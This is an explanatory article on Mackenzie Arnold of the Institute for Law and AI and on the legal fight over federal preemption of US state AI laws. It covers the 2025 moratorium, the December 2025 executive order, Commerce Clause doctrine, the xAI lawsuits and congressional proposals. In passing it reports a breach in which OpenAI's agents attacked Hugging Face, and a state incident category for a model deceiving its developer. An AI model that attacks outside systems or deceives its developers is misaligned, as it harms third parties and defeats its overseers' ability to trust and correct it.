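# Mackenzie Arnold on federal preemption and the states' role in AI regulation

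## Who Mackenzie Arnold is and how federal law overrides state law

Mackenzie Arnold is the Managing Director of US Law and Policy at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), an independent legal research organisation that advises legislatures and regulators on artificial intelligence. LawAI lists Arnold's research subjects as administrative law, agency decision making and liability. Arnold has a law degree from Harvard, worked in public health law at a New York nonprofit, and clerked for Judge Joseph A. Greenaway, Jr. of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Some pages, such as Arnold's Lawfare biography, still give an earlier title, Director of US Policy.

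Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. It became an issue in AI policy because the states acted before Congress did. By December 2025 dozens of states had passed AI laws while Congress had stalled, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. Those laws cover fake nude images, algorithmic discrimination and whistleblower protection, among other things. Technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, have complained that a patchwork of state rules could slow American companies in a race with China, Waldenberg, Gold and Duffy reported for CNN in *Trump signs executive order blocking states from enforcing their own regulations*. Since May 2025 Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to override the state laws, and LawAI's lawyers have analysed the drafts as they appeared.

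### What Arnold has said in public

Arnold's signed work on preemption consists of three short commentaries from June 2025, all co-written with Charlie Bullock of LawAI. They concern the moratorium, a proposal to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for a fixed period without replacing them with federal rules. Bullock and Arnold (2025) worked out in *The AI Moratorium* how much federal broadband money a state would put at risk and whether private companies could enforce the ban in court. Arnold and Bullock (2025) asked in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* whether those two features broke the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of the Senate's fast-track budget bills. They had drafted this commentary on 26 June as a memo, with no plan to publish it. Arnold and Bullock (2025) analysed a late change to the exemptions in a second piece with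 the main title *The AI Moratorium*. They posted it at 9:55 pm on 29 June, less than two days before the Senate voted.

These are close readings of draft text. The two lawyers point out faults and suggest fixes for the Byrd Rule problems, but they take no position on whether a moratorium would be good policy.

The press record of Arnold's comments is thinner than the summary of LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) suggests. The summary lists five outlets where the US team discussed the December 2025 executive order on preemption: CNN, the Financial Times, Politico, NBC and The Verge. A later section specifies that Arnold spoke to the first four and Bullock spoke to The Verge. LawAI reports that Arnold's interviews covered the order's legal effect and whether the administration had authority to issue it, but doesn't give Arnold's answers. CNN's written story on the signing, by Waldenberg and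 colleagues, quotes neither Arnold nor Bullock. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted the joint commentary on broadband money but credited it to unnamed "researchers" at the institute, and another of the site's articles on the same funding clause named only Bullock.

LawAI also reports that its staff briefed congressional aides on the moratorium. Its account of the US team's year includes no testimony by Arnold.

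Arnold's other public work covers related subjects. In January 2025 Arnold sat on a panel on AI and privacy convened by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. In April 2025 *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) advised a California working group on liability and insurance. A breach in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face prompted *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), published in July 2026. On 24 August 2026 Arnold joined a panel on such incidents at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. "Voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient," Arnold said in a statement that LawAI published afterwards. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate, but did not say there whether Congress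 or the states should require it.

Bullock alone wrote most of what LawAI has published on preemption. LawAI lists federal preemption of state AI laws among Bullock's research subjects but not among Arnold's. Bullock wrote the institute's general argument about how Congress should preempt state laws, *AI Federalism* (2025), as well as its analyses of the executive order and its July 2026 assessment of the main House bill. Arnold leads Bullock's team but does not necessarily share Bullock's conclusions. Arnold's own record on preemption consists of three commentaries from a single month, each written with one co-author, and four press interviews that LawAI mentions without reporting what Arnold said.

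### The Supremacy Clause and the two kinds of preemption

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land and binds state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. Regulations that a federal agency issues within its statutory powers can have the same effect. A presidential order, by contrast, does not change what the states may do, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

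Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers found that Congress has tended to override state law on new technologies for three reasons: to stop conflicting laws from splitting up a national industry, to keep one outlier state from setting the rules for everyone else, and to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security.

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes the override into the statute, and the statute's wording determines how much state law it overrides. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but Bullock points out that it left alone state rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. The medical device clause, by contrast, forbids any state requirement that differs from the federal one, so it overrides more state law as federal requirements are added. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the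 Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the moratorium would also have been express preemption, because its text directly prohibited states from enforcing certain laws.

Preemption is implied when a court infers it from a statute that has no preemption clause, or whose clause does not cover the case. Courts recognise three forms of implied preemption.

Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for failing to carry federal immigration papers, even though Arizona had copied the federal requirement. Once Congress occupies a field, even a state rule that agrees with federal law is preempted. Fields can be narrow. Bullock notes that courts read the Federal Power Act of 1935 to displace most state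 regulation of interstate wholesale electricity sales but to leave retail sales to the states.

Impossibility preemption applies only where nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, which is a hard test to meet. *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963) concerned California's ban on avocados with less than 8 percent oil. Some Florida avocados met the federal maturity standard but failed California's. The Supreme Court found no impossibility, since the growers could have left the fruit on the tree longer.

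Obstacle preemption is the loosest of the three. It applies when a company can obey both laws but the state law frustrates what Congress was trying to achieve, so the argument is about Congress's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, and the Court held that a state lawsuit demanding airbags would defeat that choice. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company argued that federal approval of its warning label ruled out a state verdict that the label was inadequate. The Court disagreed because it did not think Congress had meant federal approval to settle whether a drug's warnings were adequate.

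### Why it matters whether Congress writes a clause

Congress can use an express preemption clause to decide in advance which state laws survive. The clause can set a federal floor, which states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which they may not. If Congress stays silent, judges decide case by case, often years later. In areas that states have traditionally regulated, judges start from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace state law. Silence therefore tends to favour the states, but it leaves a long period in which nobody knows which rules will survive.

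Arnold takes no general position in the three commentaries on whether Congress should preempt expressly or leave the question to courts. But the commentaries show how an express clause can still leave the question to judges. The amendment of late June 2025 exempted certain state laws from the moratorium only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock called this standard unclear and expected extensive litigation over it. They seem right, because a court applying it would have to weigh burdens, which is close to what courts already do when Congress has written nothing about preemption.

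The commentaries also explain how a company would use such a clause. The moratorium's text said that no state receiving the money "may enforce" the forbidden laws, and the ban did not depend on a decision by the Department of Commerce. Bullock and Arnold concluded that private parties could probably enforce it themselves. They relied on *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), in which an airline had used the 1978 Act to block state officials from policing its fare advertising. They wrote that a company expecting a state to sue could first ask a federal court to declare the state law preempted, while one already sued by a state could raise preemption as a defence and have the case thrown out. If Congress did not want companies to have these options, they wrote, it could specify that the only penalty for a state was the loss of the new broadband money.

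### An invented example: 3 days or 15

Suppose, as an invented example, that a state requires AI developers to report serious incidents within 3 days and a federal statute gives them 15. A developer reports on day 10, the state sues, and the developer argues that federal law preempts the 3-day rule.

If the federal statute has an express preemption clause, the court begins with its words. A clause barring "any state requirement to report AI incidents" decides the case for the developer. So does one modelled on the medical device law, because the state's 3-day deadline differs from the federal 15-day deadline. If the clause lets states set stricter deadlines, the state wins. Vaguer wording would leave the outcome open to argument. The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims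 To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A duty to report an incident might count as targeting development if the incident happened during internal testing. The developer has a harder case if it happened in a product already on sale.

Without the clause, the developer might argue that Congress has occupied the whole field of AI incident reporting. One deadline in one statute is weak evidence of that. The argument would be stronger if Congress had also created a federal investigator, defined every category of incident and set the penalties. If the argument succeeded, federal law would override even a state rule with the same 15-day limit.

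Impossibility preemption does not apply, because a developer that reports to both governments on day 2 has obeyed both laws, just as the Florida growers could have by picking later. It would apply only if federal law prohibited what the state demanded, for instance by forbidding any disclosure until federal investigators had finished.

The developer could still argue that the state rule is an obstacle to Congress's purpose. It would say that Congress chose 15 days because engineers need time to find the cause, early reports are often wrong, and news of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. The 3-day rule would then upset a balance that Congress struck on purpose, as in *Geier*. The state would reply that Congress wanted governments to learn of incidents quickly, that 15 days is an outer limit, and that a faster report serves the same purpose, which makes the case closer to *Wyeth*. The deadlines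 alone cannot settle the dispute, so a court would look for evidence of why Congress chose 15 days. If the statute and its history offered none, the state would have the stronger argument.

### The federal dispute, May 2025 to December 2026

- May 2025: the House passed the first version of the moratorium, as Bullock recounts, in a budget bill.
- June 2025: senators tied the moratorium to new broadband funding, the change that prompted Bullock and Arnold to write.
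- 29 June 2025: Arnold and Bullock reported that the latest text cut the period from ten years to five.
- 1 July 2025: the Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, a tally that Alvarez (2025) gives in a report for the Center for American Progress.
- November 2025: House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez.
- Early December 2025: that attempt failed too, LAist reported.
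- 11 December 2025: President Trump signed an order that, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes, told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- January 2026: the Justice Department announced the task force, according to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*.
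- March 2026: the White House released a framework that called for broad preemption, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Trump administration AI plan would preempt state laws* noted.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward the Great American AI Act with a three-year bar on state laws, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
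- July 2026: a slimmer successor, the FRONTIER Act, narrowed preemption to three specific functions, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.
- 29 November 2026: the privacy group EPIC was arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).
- 2 December 2026: a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still at odds over preemption, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported.

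## Whether state AI laws can be struck down without an act of Congress

On 11 December 2025, days after an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed, President Trump tried to act without Congress. He signed an executive order of just under 1,400 words, most of them instructions to federal agencies. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, went through them section by section. Trump told:

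- the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, which would sue states over AI laws that the Attorney General considers unlawful
- the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them
- all agencies to check whether they could withhold other discretionary grants from states with disfavoured AI laws
- the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national AI transparency standard that would override state ones
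- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue guidance arguing that the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides certain state AI laws
- two White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The draft bill had to leave state child safety laws alone. Bullock pointed out that this exception does not cover the lawsuits or the grants, although David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would not push back on child safety laws.

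### Why an order cannot preempt state law

An executive order binds officials who work for the president, not the states, and Bullock notes that this one contains no claim to preempt anything. Each agency therefore has to find its authority elsewhere.

The FTC's route is a form of implied preemption. Trump's order claimed that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" (quoted in Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. If a state required an AI product to give untrue answers, a company could not obey both governments, and the state law would have to yield. DLA Piper (2025) reads the order this way. The weak step is the factual claim that the state law requires untrue answers. An employer can, for example, make a hiring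 tool less discriminatory by removing an irrelevant variable, without telling anybody anything false. FTC guidance would not settle the matter, since it only gives the agency's opinion of what the statute means.

The FCC has a similar difficulty, because it would have to show that the power Congress gave it over communication by wire and radio extends to what AI developers disclose about their models. Harvard Law Review's essay on executive preemption points out that courts have often required a clear statement from Congress before letting an agency displace state law in areas that states traditionally regulate.

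Bullock thought the order's threat to funding was the part most likely to change what states do. The order put at risk the part of the $42.45 billion broadband programme that will not go to building networks, by one estimate more than $21 billion. The administration's legal room is also limited here, because Congress must authorise any condition on a grant, the condition must relate to the grant's purpose, and states must be able to see it clearly in advance. But a threat can influence states even if it would not survive in court. Bullock cited Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry's observation that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it.

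So far the deterrent looks weak. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* that states were increasingly regulating AI. Their bills had become narrower, but Levy attributed this to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills as too hard on the industry. The law firm Gibson Dunn had advised companies in *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws.

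### Arnold's comments and the claim about interstate commerce

There is no known published statement by Arnold on the order or on whether state AI laws unlawfully regulate interstate commerce. NPR's report on the order, which LAist carried, quotes John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, responding to Sacks, but does not quote Arnold.

Sacks had argued that the federal government's power over interstate commerce lets it set aside the states' AI laws. Bergmayer replied that states regulate interstate commerce all the time, and that the Supreme Court had recently approved of this in a case about pork. Sacks's argument also supports only a preemption statute, not a presidential order, because the Constitution gives the commerce power to Congress.

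The task force needs a different argument. According to the order, as Ropes & Gray quotes it, state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". This refers to the Dormant Commerce Clause, a rule judges have inferred from Congress's commerce power, which bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce. Courts could strike down state AI laws that broke this rule, even if Congress had passed no law on the subject.

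### The Dormant Commerce Clause tests

A state law is almost always invalid if it discriminates against out-of-state business to benefit local business. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, told Axios that such discrimination is the core of the doctrine (*Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*, 2025). Bullock gives the example of an AI law that would fail because it put heavy duties on out-of-state developers and exempted local ones.

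A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had required a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, although the grower had a packing plant just across the border in California. Arizona's only interest was the reputation of its growers. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement and held that a burden on interstate commerce must not be "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The word "clearly" favours the state, since a law does not fail merely because a judge thinks its burden slightly outweighs its benefits.

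The Supreme Court has also held that a state may not apply its law to commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. Read broadly, that holding would threaten many state laws, since a rule for goods sold in California often changes how people make them in Iowa.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court rejected the broad reading. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the pigs lived, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers asked for a near-automatic rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state, and did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers. No justice accepted the proposed rule.

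The justices disagreed about the *Pike* test. Three, led on this point by Justice Gorsuch, thought judges had no way to weigh the welfare of pigs against the costs to farmers. The other six wanted to keep the test. Four of those six, led by Chief Justice Roberts, thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, including a 9.2 percent rise in costs that would affect farms as far away as North Carolina. Justice Barrett, one of the first three, agreed with them about the burden but thought no court could do the weighing, so the producers lost.

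*Ross* therefore left challengers with a difficult case to make. Heavy compliance costs in other states are not enough. A company attacking an even-handed law has to persuade judges that the costs clearly outweigh the benefits, and some justices don't believe judges can make that comparison. But five justices did see a substantial burden in the pork law at issue, which Bergmayer's summary of the case omits. Paul Hastings fairly observes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws* that the balancing test gives courts so much discretion that the result is hard to predict.

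### The case from Andreessen Horowitz, and the replies

Bullock presumes that the order's commerce argument comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the outcome. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made the argument for the firm in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, three months before Trump signed the order. They accept that few state AI bills openly discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and that states may punish fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses of AI within their borders. They object to laws that regulate how companies develop models.

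Perault and Ramaswamy base much of their case on the details of *Ross*. The pork farmers in that case could follow California's rules on every farm, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there. A developer that releases an open model, which anyone can download and run, has no such choice. New York's RAISE Act, in the form they analysed, covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A developer in another state could be liable because a stranger used its model in New York, even if its licence forbade that. A California bill, AB 1018, had no geographic limit, so by their reading it could reach a developer in Washington State that had never done business in California.

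The costs would also fall more heavily on small companies. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. A start-up without a lawyer has to divert engineers to write assessments. They add that the safety benefit may not be real, because a small team that has to study catastrophic risks has less time to fix ordinary faults that affect more people. Roberts similarly worried in *Ross* that California's rule might leave the pigs worse off.

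They overstate one point when they write that Roberts's group would have invalidated the pork law. Those four justices would only have sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the producers had a valid claim under *Pike*.

Bullock's main reply is that whether safety rules make people safer is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature had made it by an overwhelming majority. Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". In *Pike* itself, the Court noted that Arizona's packing rule was not safety legislation, a field where courts have long accepted local regulation. These are good reasons to expect judges to defer to a state on whether a risk is worth guarding against, but they don't help if the law reaches a developer with no connection to the state.

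Harvard Law Review's essay concludes that AI companies can adapt to the burdens of state laws as websites have. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers then had no way to tell which readers were in New York. Websites can now locate their users and change what they offer state by state, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) when it upheld a Texas age check for pornography sites.

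That works for a chatbot or a hiring tool that a company runs on its own servers. It works less well for rules about training, since training a separate model for each state would be expensive. It hardly works for open models, because their developers cannot control where people run them. *Paxton* was also a free speech case, so it supports the point about commerce only by analogy. These replies are weakest against Perault and Ramaswamy's argument about small open-source developers.

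### How California's SB 53 would fare

SB 53 is a good test because the leaked draft of the order attacked it by name. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The final order dropped the reference to SB 53, and Bullock judged that this cut the chance of federal action against the law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

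SB 53 should pass the discrimination test easily. It treats California companies and others alike, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, so California is burdening its own industry. Perault and Ramaswamy suspect that some safety laws protect large local companies from challengers elsewhere. SB 53's revenue threshold is evidence against that in its case, because it spares small challengers.

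Under *Pike*, the burden is the cost of writing, publishing and following a safety framework. Bullock says every frontier developer already creates and publishes one, which makes the added cost small. A challenger could answer that the added benefit must then be small too, but SB 53 turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty that a company cannot quietly drop when a competitor pulls ahead. Even if the benefit were modest, a modest cost would not be "clearly excessive" in relation to it. Because the law does not specify how to build a model, developers don't need a separate version for California.

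A challenger has a stronger argument under the limits on regulating conduct in other states. A company might make all its safety decisions in Texas and still have to publish them under California law. Perault and Ramaswamy raise this objection to New York's disclosure rules. They also point out that some courts still enforce the limits after *Ross*. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Minnesota law because it controlled what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states. SB 53, however, does not set the terms of sales. A developer that does business in California also has a real connection to the state, unlike the Washington company in the AB 1018 example. A large developer that stayed out of California entirely would have a better claim, but it is hard to think of such a developer.

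SB 53 would therefore probably survive, and Bullock predicted the same for the best-known frontier safety laws. The First Amendment may be the greater threat to it. Perault and Ramaswamy cite recent rulings in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that comparable disclosure requirements for social media companies violated free speech.

### The Colorado lawsuit and where it stands

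The lawsuits that followed the order have concerned speech and equality at least as much as commerce. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images solely on free speech grounds, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department supported the company. On 4 September 2026 the court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. The company also failed to get an injunction against a California law on disclosing training data. That dispute is before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

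Colorado's law was the main target from the start. The state passed SB 24-205 in 2024 to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls it the broadest AI measure that any state had enacted. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) recounts that xAI sued on 9 April 2026, claiming violations of the Dormant Commerce Clause and of the rights to free speech, due process and equal protection. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, its first court action against a state AI law under the order. In an argument unrelated to commerce, the department said that the law's exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination allowed unequal treatment without the justification that the Constitution requires.

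No judge has had to rule on these claims, because both sides agreed to wait for the legislature. On 27 April a magistrate judge in Colorado's federal trial court suspended enforcement (USDC Colorado, 2026). The order requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the law or for any replacement. The state cannot penalise violations that occur before the court decides that request or within 14 days afterwards.

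Colorado then repealed the law. Its replacement, SB 26-189, dates from 14 May and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The federal lawsuit may have hastened the change but did not start it, since Colorado's governor and attorney general had already asked legislators in May 2025 to delay the law until January 2027, according to xAI's own complaint (2026).

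Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the new rules on 26 October. The court appears not to have ruled on the commerce claim by early December 2026. xAI's 28 days begin only when the rules are final, and the company may first have to amend its complaint to challenge the new law instead of the old one.

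## Whether Congress should override state AI laws without replacing them

Whether state AI laws last depends mostly on Congress, because neither the executive order nor the lawsuits that followed it have settled the question. Congress could leave the laws alone, replace them with federal rules, or bar them without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Much of the argument over the last option is about whether having fifty different sets of state rules is worse than having no rules.

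### The cost of a patchwork

A company that sells an AI product nationwide has to find out what each state requires, and may have to write a separate notice or assessment for each. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who both support preemption, made this complaint in the title of a May 2025 Lawfare article, "1,000 AI Bills: Time for Congress to Get Serious about Preemption". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that faulted the 2025 proposals for offering no federal replacement, agreed that uniform rules would in principle spare start-ups high compliance costs, reduce legal confusion and help American firms compete abroad.

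Most bills never become law, though, and Bullock argued in late 2025 that the state AI laws then in force put no significant burden on anyone. The frontier safety laws also differ less than the term "patchwork" suggests. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes the transparency rules in California's SB 53 as substantially identical to those in New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. A developer that complies with California's law has done much of the work of complying with the other two, although Illinois also requires audits.

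That similarity partly supports a different complaint, that one state ends up setting national policy. If a company changes how it tests a model to satisfy California, the change also affects users in Ohio, whose voters had no say. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act, wrote in an op-ed that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50", so users' protection should not depend on where they live (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Both complaints are good reasons to want a federal standard, but poor reasons to want no standard at all.

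### The cost of a vacuum

If Congress bars state AI laws without replacing them, the harms those laws address go unregulated unless an older law covers them. Texas, for example, forbids developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Idaho requires companies that run chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Congress would also lose the chance to learn from the states' mistakes and successes. The Great American AI Act takes some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, as Bullock notes. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination drew heavy criticism and has since been repealed, so Congress can avoid repeating it. State experiments do burden companies, which had to prepare for a Colorado law that never came into force.

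Most supporters of the moratorium said that Congress would write federal rules later. Bullock thinks a ban on state laws would make that less likely, because preemption is the main thing Congress can offer in exchange for industry accepting regulation. Once companies had it, they would have less reason to bargain.

He also looked at how Congress had treated railroads, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet, and found that it preempted state laws only after deciding how to regulate the technology itself. The Carnegie Endowment's historical study reached similar conclusions. Its researchers wrote that legislators need not settle the division of power "all in one go". This history cannot prove that a moratorium would have failed, because Congress had never tried one so broad. Bullock concedes there are reasonable arguments for breaking with precedent: a polarised Congress may get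 few chances to preempt, and bad early rules can be hard to remove.

### Bullock's case for narrow, gradual preemption

Bullock's best example is electricity. In the 1880s power plants stood within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. Alternating current then let utilities sell power over long distances, and courts struck down state rules on interstate sales. Congress did not step in until 1935. Nobody in 1890 could have drawn the right line between state and federal authority, because the interstate market did not exist yet. A ban on state electricity laws then would have left the federal government to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

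Arnold concludes that Congress should preempt state laws a little at a time and match what it overrides to what it enacts. For instance, a federal law on AI whistleblowers and transparency would override state laws on those two subjects but leave state laws on self-driving cars in place. In his view, Congress may also deregulate, but only after deciding that neither level of government should regulate a specific, well-understood activity. Any ban on state regulation should be short. Bullock suggested two years and thought even three might be too long, because ChatGPT had been out for less than three years when he wrote.

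He praised a proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, for specifying which kinds of state laws it would override. The proposal would create federal transparency rules and preempt state laws in four categories: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Bullock found the last category too broad but preferred the list to a general ban.

Bullock thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development. He admits that going slowly on preemption will let some bad state laws take effect, but he expects those laws to strengthen the case for preempting them, as Colorado's did.

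### What Arnold has said about federal standards

Arnold is not known to have said whether preemption should depend on federal standards, or to have commented on the federal proposals of 2026. The closest known passage is in Weil and Arnold's April 2025 comments to California's working group. Some commentators wanted to shield AI developers from state tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, if the developers met transparency and evaluation requirements. Weil and Arnold replied that such requirements "alone do not merit the removal of background tort law protections".

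The working group's draft had suggested that insurance could push companies to take public safety into account. Weil and Arnold answered that insurance complements clear liability but cannot replace it. A company that does not expect to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to insure against it and too little reason to prevent it. Making insurance compulsory would not help, because insurers price policies by the claims they expect. If the law blocks those claims, a dangerous developer pays no more than a careful one. Weil and Arnold list federal preemption among the things that could block them.

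Weil and Arnold make a similar point about transparency with an analogy to climate change. The science has been clear for decades, but that knowledge did not change what fossil fuel companies had to pay for their emissions. A carbon price would have, and they think liability can do the same for AI. They accept that there may be a case for limiting liability in fields such as health care, where injuries are common even when everyone is careful. They think the case for liability is strongest for extreme risks and for harm to people who never agreed to a contract with the developer.

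This position is about overriding tort law, and it does not settle what Arnold thinks about overriding statutes such as SB 53. Arnold's August 2026 statement, published by LawAI (2026), is closer to a list of what a good statute would contain. Arnold asked for mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate serious incidents, defined government response capabilities, and "greater visibility into internal deployments", meaning models that companies use themselves without releasing them.

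In an article a month earlier, Arnold and Llerena explained why existing state laws fall short. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident count only if harm actually occurs, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach arguably met none of these definitions. Arnold and Llerena want unexpected events to be reported before anyone is hurt, and they want agencies to have the power to update the rules. They also expect the federal government to "often be the central actor" on national security risks, because states lack the resources and expertise.

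Favouring strong federal reporting rules would be consistent with all this, and so would objecting to a federal law that copied the states' narrow definition and then stopped them from widening it. Arnold has not published either view, so both are inferences.

### Three federal designs

The three main proposals differ most in what they would put in place of state law.

| Proposal | State laws overridden | Duration | Replacement |
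|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years, later cut to five | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | AI laws that "impose undue burdens" | Depends on the statute Congress writes | Federal statutes not yet written |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years | Transparency, incident reporting and audits for frontier developers |

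The moratorium, which the Senate struck by 99 votes to 1, was the broadest proposal. The version the R Street Institute described covered cities and counties as well as states.

The White House framework is a request to Congress and does not override any state law by itself. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) sees it as a shift in strategy, since lawsuits can challenge only one state law at a time. If Congress adopts the phrase "undue burdens" without defining it, Arnold and Bullock's objection to similar wording in the last version of the moratorium will also apply.

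The Great American AI Act offers much more in return. As Bullock describes the draft, frontier companies would have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and licensed outside auditors would check their work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, would get $100 million a year and become a regulator.

For three years, however, states could not add their own laws on model development to these requirements. In *Reps Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who objected that the draft turns a floor "into a federal ceiling". The Center for American Progress prefers a floor, on the model of the Clean Air Act. A floor protects people in every state but does not give companies the uniformity they want. Under the Clean Air Act's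 compromise for new cars, only California can seek a waiver to set its own emission standards. Other states can copy California's rules but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two standards.

### The dispute over "generally applicable" laws

Both the moratorium and the Great American AI Act exempt "generally applicable" laws. At a minimum, the phrase means laws that do not single out AI, so it covers a ban on fraud but not SB 53. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, shows that little else about its meaning is certain. It is unclear, for example, whether the phrase covers Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids using any technology to copy a musician's voice without permission. The act does not single out AI, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made copying voices easy.

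A judge who looks only at the text would exempt the ELVIS Act, but states could then avoid preemption by leaving the words "artificial intelligence" out of their bills. Considering the purpose would prevent this, but the judge would have to decide what legislators had in mind and might strike down a law that applies equally to a human impersonator.

Older laws that burden AI more than other technologies raise a separate difficulty. Suppose a state has long required lenders to explain every refusal in writing. A loan officer can do that easily, but a lender using a neural network may struggle. Bullock found no court decision that settles how to treat such laws in AI preemption, and he expects courts to disagree. Companies could wait years to learn which rules bind them, even though preemption was supposed to end that uncertainty.

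### Where development ends and deployment begins

The Great American AI Act adds a second boundary. It would override only laws on "development". The draft defines this as what a developer does with a model before deployment: setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use.

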